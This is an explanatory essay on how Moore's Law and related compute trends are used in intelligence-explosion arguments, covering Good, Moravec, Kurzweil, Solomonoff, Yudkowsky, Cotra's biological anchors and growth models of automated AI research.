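# Moore's Law in arguments about an intelligence explosion

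## What Moore's Law measures and what an intelligence explosion would be

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems carry out the research that improves AI, so that progress keeps accelerating without any increase in human effort. Writers on the future of AI have connected the two for decades, partly because AI programs run on chips and chips are the best-known case of a technology that improved exponentially for half a century. Connecting them requires care because "Moore's Law" has become a loose name for several trends that now move at very different speeds, and because steady exponential growth, however fast, is not enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

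### Four trends under one name

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the original observation in the magazine *Electronics* in 1965. Putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but past some point defects multiply and the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, there is a number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Moore noted that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected the doubling to continue for a decade, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. He attributed the earlier growth to finer features, larger chips and cleverer layouts, and he thought little room remained to improve layouts. The often-quoted eighteen-month version comes from an Intel colleague, David House,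 and concerned the performance of chips, not their transistor count.

Transistor counts still grow at something like Moore's 1975 rate, though part of the growth now comes from packaging. Nvidia's leading AI chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020, 80 billion in 2022, 208 billion in 2024 (Blackwell) and 336 billion in the Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026. The count therefore doubled every 2.3 years. But Blackwell and Rubin each join two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the doubling time per piece is closer to four years. One company's products are only a rough gauge of transistor density across the industry.

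The speed of a single processor stopped rising in step with transistor counts around 2004. Until then, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a chip could run faster without running hotter. Once lower voltages let too much current leak, heat limited the clock rate. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in 2004 and peak at about 6 gigahertz now, a gain of roughly 2 percent a year. Designers have used the extra transistors to add more processors that work in parallel. This suits AI well, because the arithmetic inside a neural network splits easily into pieces that run at the same time, but it helps much less with computations whose steps must run in sequence.

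Price-performance is the number of computations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The uncertainty is wide (36 to 66 percent a year), and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as Blackwell chips took over the market. Growth has been similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance over some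 nine years, or just under 50 percent a year.

These are peak ratings from specification sheets, and real workloads often fall well short of them. The prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's 2022 H100, while Nvidia's newer GB300 gives only 2.3 times as much. This gap exists partly because Google buys its own chips at close to production cost. Price-performance could therefore jump if Nvidia cut its margins, without any advance in engineering.

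Installed AI compute, the total capacity of all AI chips in use, grows faster than any of these. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running, and estimates that the stock tripled during that year. In the longer series of quarterly sales, the computing power of the AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips are counted. Installed compute can grow at a different rate from sales in any one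 year, but if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would eventually grow at that rate too.

An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months, is too high for the present because it covers the period from 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. But raw computing power may understate what newer chips add for some purposes. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much over a year as computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for running agents is arguably the more relevant measure for arguments about how many AI researchers the world's chips could run.

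### Better chips and more chips

Installed compute grows both because chips improve and because buyers spend more, and only the improvement in chips resembles what Moore described. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as the year before, then spending must grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in compute per dollar accounts for a little over two-fifths of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Spending had an even larger role in the older figures. With total growth of 3.3-fold a year and the improvement of about 30 percent a year that Epoch AI cites as the historical norm, spending had to grow about 2.5-fold a year.

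These averages cover slightly different periods and don't show a large shift from one year to the next. The following split, in constant dollars, comes from adding up the quarterly spending figures that Epoch AI published with its price-performance estimate.

| Change on the year before | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
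| 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

The data may cover some manufacturers less fully in 2023, which would somewhat inflate the spending factor for 2024, but the two years still differ clearly. In 2024 buyers roughly tripled their spending on chips that offered only slightly better value. In 2025 spending grew much more slowly, and more of the growth in computing power came from the better value of Blackwell chips.

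Extrapolating installed compute therefore means forecasting budgets as well as engineering, and the two have different limits. Capital spending on AI was approaching 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product, so the spending factor cannot stay far above 1 for many more years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

### Good's argument and the quantity it leaves open

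The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form in 1965, the same year as Moore's article. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can. That machine could then design an even better one, and so Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

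Most later critics have challenged the step to "unquestionably". A machine may be able to design a better successor, but the successor might be only slightly better, and the next improvement might take much more work. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue forever without adding up to more than twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

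Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can invest its output in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the question is how much more capable each unit invested makes that mind or its successor. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. The Chicago reactor ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

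The length of each round of reinvestment matters as well as the return on it. An AI system can reinvest quickly by rewriting its own software, but it has to wait if it needs new chip factories. Yudkowsky described three broad positions: a "fizzle", in which exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in performance; a "combustion", in which AI speeds up the world economy gradually, a view he associated with the economist Robin Hanson; and an explosion, in which an AI gets large returns over short cycles. He argued for large returns on the grounds that an AI could do the equivalent of enlarging its own brain or speeding up its own neurons, which humans have never been able to do despite reinvesting the gains from agriculture and science for millennia.

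Developers can make an AI system more capable through hardware or software, so researchers often combine the two in a single quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If new algorithms reach the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines software efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The physical compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so their effective compute would have grown about 13-fold a year. This estimate is loose because gains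 at the scale of GPT-2 may not carry over to much larger models.

### When feedback accelerates progress

A short equation shows why feedback alone is not enough. Let S be the level of some technology, such as software efficiency, and suppose that a fixed number of people work on improving it. In suitable units,

dS/dt = S^(1−β).

S appears on both sides, so this is already a feedback loop in which the level of the technology affects how fast it improves. The parameter β measures diminishing returns, or how much harder each advance makes the next one. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). If β is above zero, the growth rate falls toward zero as S rises. If β is zero, the growth rate stays constant and S grows exponentially. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next one easier and the growth rate rises with S.

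Cunningham and colleagues derive the same three regimes in a more general model. They note evidence that β is above zero in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. On this account, Moore's Law was a feedback loop that would have fizzled on its own, and the industry kept progress exponential by adding researchers.

It is often easier to think about the same parameter the other way up. Returns to research, written r, is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. If research effort E can vary, the equation becomes dS/dt = E × S^(1−β). Integrating it shows that S grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so in this simplest model r = 1/β. (Fuller models also allow for the fact that twice as many researchers working at once usually get less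 than twice as much done, which lowers r.)

Automation changes the picture because the researchers themselves become software. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort E grows in proportion to S and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β).

The growth rate is now S^(1−β), so progress accelerates if β is below 1 (equivalently, if r is above 1), whereas before β had to be below 0. The table shows how long each doubling of S takes relative to the one before.

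| β | r | Fixed human workforce | Fully automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times as long | equally long |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times as long | 0.7 times as long |

With β at 0.5 and full automation, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this growth to infinity. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition, in which the growth rate rises with no growth in outside inputs. In the wider debate, this weaker condition usually counts as an explosion. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and β need not stay constant, so a real acceleration might be a spurt that ends when some other input runs short.

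Real automation is also partial. If a 1 percent gain in S raises research effort by only φ percent, the exponent in the equation becomes 1 − β + φ, and progress accelerates only when φ exceeds β. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI is to this point, measuring its capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. In their calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From the speedups that AI engineers report, they put the actual gain at around 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold but rising. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because engineers' reports about their own productivity are weak evidence and Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation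 as back-of-the-envelope.

Links between technologies can also offset diminishing returns. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. The number of AI researchers then depends on effective compute, so better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. If r is 0.67 for each, progress in either one alone would slow down even with full automation. Together they accelerate, because in this simple model the returns add up, and 0.67 + 0.67 is more than 1. The model optimistically assumes that new chips come into use without delay.

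Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the general case for a network of technologies. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation of research elsewhere leads to growth without bound within six years. Because this result depends on full automation of software research, it is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI's present contribution is still too small.

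Writers on the intelligence explosion use the hardware trend in four ways. Some use it to predict when affordable computers will match the human brain. Others treat it as evidence about research, because the chip industry has a long record of how much effort each doubling took. Writers also use the trend to estimate how many AI systems could do research at once, which depends on the number and quality of chips. Finally, they use it to consider whether a shortage of chips could hold back AI research, however capable those systems are.

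## The view that hardware trends set the date of machine superintelligence

The simplest way to predict the date of human-level AI from hardware trends is to estimate how much computing the human brain does, extend the price-performance curve, and find the year when an affordable computer will match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument famous, and both predicted this would happen in the 2020s. Both thought a fast enough computer would still need the right software, which they expected researchers to develop once enough computing power was available.

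### Two estimates of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because engineers had already copied much of what the retina does. A human retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up in proportion gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

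Moravec checked the brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate because there is no independent evidence for that fraction.

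Moravec also blamed AI's poor record on weak hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines, which stayed at around a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, and programs began to recognize speech and steer cars across the country. If Moravec was right, the earlier programs failed mostly because they ran on computers with only the power of an insect's brain.

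Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so he based his date on a $1,000 machine. He expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on similar estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its roughly 100 trillion connections, all working at once. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put the total at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 per connection. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*, used 10^16 for reproducing what each brain region does and 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. Using the lower figure, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one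 brain's worth of computing around 2023 and 10 billion brains' worth around 2049. He has long predicted AI that can do anything a human can by 2029 and, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, a "Singularity" by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Kurzweil thus needed a hundred times as much computing as Moravec and still expected it sooner, because he assumed that growth would speed up.

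### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) thought that Moore's Law would end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, but that computing would keep getting cheaper. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The curve ran through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each kind took over as the one before ran out of room for improvement, and Kurzweil expected a sixth to take over from integrated circuits. The time it took speed per $1,000 to double had also shrunk, from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to one year by 2001.

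Kurzweil's explanation was feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and as computers become more useful, companies spend more on improving them. The 2005 appendix turns this into equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Then

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V,

so W grows exponentially. If the resources spent on computing also grow exponentially, and multiply the right-hand side of the second equation, then the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. He rejected equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, because matter and energy are finite, so his Singularity is extremely fast growth and not literally a mathematical singularity.

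Kurzweil's equations leave out diminishing returns. In them, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, and each unit of knowledge always adds the same amount of computing power. He considered this conservative, because separate inventions often multiply each other's effects. But the chip industry faces diminishing returns, so his argument for acceleration depends on research effort growing fast enough to offset them.

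Price-performance kept growing after single processors stopped getting much faster, partly because buyers moved to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel. That resembles the hardware change Kurzweil predicted, although the new chips were still integrated circuits. But he expected the doubling time to shorten, and it has lengthened since 2001, to about 1.7 years by Epoch AI's measure. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,600 (about $900 in 1998 money), can do about 83 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second. That is close to Moravec's 10^14 and about a hundredth of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. His formula implied 22 doublings between 2000 and 2023, and about 15 happened. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use would narrow the gap but not close it.

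So Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. But having a card like this did not give anyone human-level AI in 2022. Developers trained the most capable AI systems of the time on thousands of chips and ran them in data centers.

### Who pays for the computer

Moravec's own dates had moved considerably by then, mostly because he changed his assumptions about budgets. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second. He thought an Apollo-scale project could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still held that computers could close a millionfold gap with the brain within a decade. By the mid-1980s he had given up on a large public project. He raised the brain estimate to 10^13 and expected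 a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate again, to 10^14, and settled on a $1,000 computer reaching it by about 2030.

Over those two decades the brain estimate rose a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. The budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, or more than twenty halvings. Most of the delay therefore came from Moravec lowering his estimate of what people would be willing to pay.

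Companies did eventually spend on the scale of the Apollo program, because they can train a model once and then sell its services to millions of people. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robot software on computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the result into each machine. But he calculated his date from the cost of running a mind, without including the cost of training it.

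### Adding training, software and spending

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, revised the method to focus on training costs in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She asked when the largest AI project could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take. One group of estimates assumed a neural network about as large as the brain and multiplied its size by the number of examples it would need. These estimates depend heavily on the "horizon", the length of time a system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, and Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years. Other estimates used the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, or the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution.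 She combined these estimates into a single weighted distribution. She then used trends in hardware prices, spending and software efficiency to forecast how much effective compute a developer could buy.

Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. That year Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. One reason was that she now required only AI that could automate AI research, even if it could not yet automate the rest of science. She had also found that her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 was almost ten times too low. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up research before it reaches human level, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

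In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander returned to the report and asked why even these dates looked late. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had come fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold they expected. Most of the difference came from software efficiency, which tripled each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30 percent.

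Cotra said she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She adjusted this downward because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a broad task. Later research suggested an upward adjustment instead, because progress on AlexNet had been slow due to the task already being easy, and there was much more to gain at the frontier.

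By a rough calculation, the error moved the date by about ten years. Alexander describes the model as covering a roughly trillionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2020, that increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, the model gave a date of 2030.

That result is less of a vindication than it may seem, because Crox had data that Cotra lacked, and Alexander compared 2030 with what other forecasters believed in early 2026, not with the actual arrival of human-level AI. Still, correcting the growth rates brought the model into line with those forecasts without any change to the estimates of the brain.

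### What an error about the brain costs

Kurzweil's two brain estimates, 10^16 and 10^19, differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, so the effect on the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| What the forecaster extrapolates | Doubling time | Delay from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's Law) | 2 years | 20 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.7 years | 17 years |
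| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Installed AI compute, average since 2022 | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Effective compute for training, in Crox's review | 3.5 months | 2.9 years |

The best defense of using such uncertain estimates is that even large errors in them move the forecast date only slightly. Cotra guessed that machine-learning algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* pointed out that she had based the guess largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. The complaint seems fair, but at recent rates, even if Cotra was wrong by another factor of 300, the date would move by only about two and a half years.

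But the rates in the lower rows depend on rising budgets. If spending leveled off before AI reached the threshold, hardware would improve only as fast as price-performance, and it could again take up to 17 years to make up for a thousandfold error, or less if software also improved. A rough estimate of the brain's computing power is therefore adequate only if the threshold is close enough to reach during the spending boom.

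### Whether equal computing power means equal ability

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a largely imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more sensible because people know less about how either turns computation into thought.

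On his account, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires given that knowledge. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the rising supply of hardware meets the requirement. Forecasters have a good curve only for the supply, so they cannot tell when the two will cross.

Cotra's model assumed that better software would halve the necessary computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought a smooth rate failed to capture the effect of new methods. Taken literally, it implied that researchers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train deep neural networks, and they had no standard way to get much better results from much more computing power.

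In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for the more modest purpose of setting limits on the date. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he noted that developers will probably be able to afford the computing power in even some of the report's more extreme estimates this century. Yudkowsky answered that a large amount of computing power gives an upper bound only if the design Cotra imagined would work at all.

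The researcher Carl Shulman also replied, in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argued that hardware accounted for more of the progress in AI than human research effort, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the field's history and research effort by only a few. Another commenter supported this with chess experiments. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing power than the winner. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs hardly improved however much computing power they had.

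The commenter Mark Xu suggested that these findings can be reconciled if each algorithm makes good use of extra computing power only up to some point, and new algorithms mainly raise that point. Computing power can then predict progress over several decades, even though no single algorithm would have kept improving for that long. But the prediction holds only if researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time, and hardware trends are no reason to expect that they will.

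Since 2021 the evidence has mostly favored Shulman. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI improved largely through more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency, without as large a change in method as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better in the meantime.

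A 2026 response, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, gives Yudkowsky more credit. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but the essay cites estimates that GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. It attributes much of the recent progress to models that compute for longer before answering, which Cotra's model did not anticipate. The essay also objects to averaging estimates when some make little sense, such as one in which most of the computation took place in nematode worms. Alexander had argued that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date, but this also means that the averaging added little.

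Some forecasters still use compute trends but no longer use the human brain as the benchmark. The AI Futures team, whose latest forecast is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The team bases its estimate of the effective compute required on tests by the evaluation group METR. These tests measure the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the threshold is based on the behavior of real AI systems. The team still has to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete to replace a programmer, and to assume that the trend will continue up to that point.

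### Arrival and what comes after

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive does not determine how quickly AI will improve afterwards. Two people could agree that it will arrive in 2030 but disagree about whether returns to research are above or below 1, and therefore about whether progress would then accelerate or slow down. Cotra's model stops at the arrival of transformative AI. To include AI's contribution to research, Davidson had to add assumptions about how much progress research effort produces, which cannot be derived from the trend in computing power.

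Hardware trends do help estimate the cost of running more copies of an AI once it exists. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a fixed budget will run ten times as many copies of the same AI in five to six years. How much those extra copies would speed up research is a separate question.

Kurzweil extended his forecast past human-level AI by continuing the same curve. He expected computing power equal to a human brain's to cost one cent by about 2037, about eight years after he expected machines to match people. This assumes that chips would keep following the curve after AI had taken over the research. Yudkowsky challenged that assumption in person around 2004.

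## The view that chip progress would speed up once researchers run on chips

Yudkowsky challenged a chart on which Kurzweil had marked when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as one human brain, a thousand brains, and a billion brains. All three points lay on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked why computers would keep improving at the pace human engineers had set once minds with a billion times as much computing power could work on them. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them, so the dates on the chart would still hold. Yudkowsky did not treat this off-the-cuff reply as Kurzweil's settled view.

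Yudkowsky thought the Moore's Law curve should bend upward. Engineers produce Moore's Law, so faster engineers should make chips improve faster. If the engineers are programs, every improvement in chips also speeds up the engineers making the next one. In the simplest version of the argument, computing speed becomes infinite within three years.

### Why the doublings get shorter

Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. (Arguments of this kind usually treat Moore's Law as a trend in speed, not in transistor counts.) Suppose that programs that think at human speed on today's computers then take over the engineers' work, and that a doubling still takes them 18 months of subjective time, which is time as the programs experience it.

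The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they get through the next 18 subjective months in 9 calendar months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

and infinitely many doublings fit into it.

This sum assumes that researchers get no faster until each doubling is complete. In the continuous version they benefit from every small gain immediately. Let y be the subjective time that has passed, in units chosen so that computer speed is e^y. Subjective time passes at a rate equal to computer speed, so

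y′ = e^y.

The solution is y = −ln(c − t), where c is a constant. Computer speed is then 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches c. If the researchers start at human speed, this takes 18/ln 2, or about 26, months.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives the fullest derivation and states its four assumptions: the whole economy, including customers and investors as well as engineers, runs on the chips it makes; robots get faster in step with the chips, so the researchers can handle equipment at their own speed; chips have not reached their physical limits; and better chips make each mind faster, even if the improvement consists of more processors working in parallel. Yudkowsky defended the last assumption on the grounds that brains are highly parallel, so a simulated brain could speed up by spreading over more processors. This works only until every part of the brain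 that can run at the same time has its own processor. After that, more processors would allow more researchers but not faster ones.

Yudkowsky said that nothing like this would happen, and used the example only to show how feedback changes the shape of a growth curve. The same calculation works when progress is uneven. If chip progress hit a stall that would take human researchers ten years to overcome, and the researchers were running 64 times as fast as people by then, the stall would last about two months.

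### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a version of the argument more than twenty years earlier, based on how many artificial researchers money could buy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. If x is the computing power that a dollar buys and R is annual spending on AI researchers, then

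dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = A c.

In the first equation, each dollar adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose A so that humans alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, the cost halves every two years. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite in finite time.

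The date depends only weakly on the budget. If annual spending is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that budget, they take a little over 21 years. In his own example, Solomonoff expected 10,000 machines with the computing power of a brain to cost $100 million by about 2025, and calculated that spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity in about 11 years. He did not take this literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply, but he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

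Moravec worked with knowledge instead of money. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), named after the science fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", W is the world's knowledge and V is computing power, with V = e^W. Each new piece of knowledge therefore multiplies computing power by the same factor. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1 and computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V, which is the same equation as Yudkowsky's. Moravec considered a mixture the most realistic:

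dW/dt = 1 + V.

With an 18-month doubling time at the start, this equation reaches infinity exactly 18 months after computers match people's contribution. Ten years before it reaches infinity, computers contribute only 1 percent as much as people, and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential. Decades of steady doubling are therefore poor evidence against a later acceleration, though they aren't evidence for one either.

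Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic. It fits innovations that are independent, so that their gains multiply. For example, combining a program that needs half the computation with a circuit that packs in twice as many switches gives a fourfold gain. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so Moravec looked for the weakest dependence of computing power on knowledge that would still produce a singularity. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's equations, growth is only exponential. The equations produce a singularity again if computing power grows as the square of knowledge, which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

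Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated when x reaches infinity in equations of the form dx/dt = x^p with p above 1, which include the earlier equation for fully automated research with β below 1. The closer p is to 1, the later this happens. If p is 1.1 and computing power starts out doubling every 18 months, it reaches infinity in about 22 years, and its growth rate takes 11 years to double. During the first decade, people might notice only that computing power was growing somewhat faster than Moore's Law predicts.

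Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, called the process a "speed explosion" and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. The two could also reinforce each other. If each machine needs two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. Physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but Chalmers thought human brains were probably nowhere near the physical limits. He did not use hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because he considered software the bigger obstacle. He thought a speed explosion might follow human-level AI, whenever it came.

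### Harder doublings and fixed delays

The series 18, 9, 4.5 depends on every doubling taking the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as much research as the last. Since researchers run twice as fast after each doubling, each one takes k/2 times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if k is below 2, and the total is then 18/(1 − k/2) months; otherwise there is no finite total. In the notation used earlier, k = 2^β, so k is below 2 exactly when returns to research, r, are above 1.

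Kurzweil's improvised reply amounts to the claim that k is 2. Chips would get twice as hard to improve each time the researchers became twice as fast, so the doubling time would stay at 18 months.

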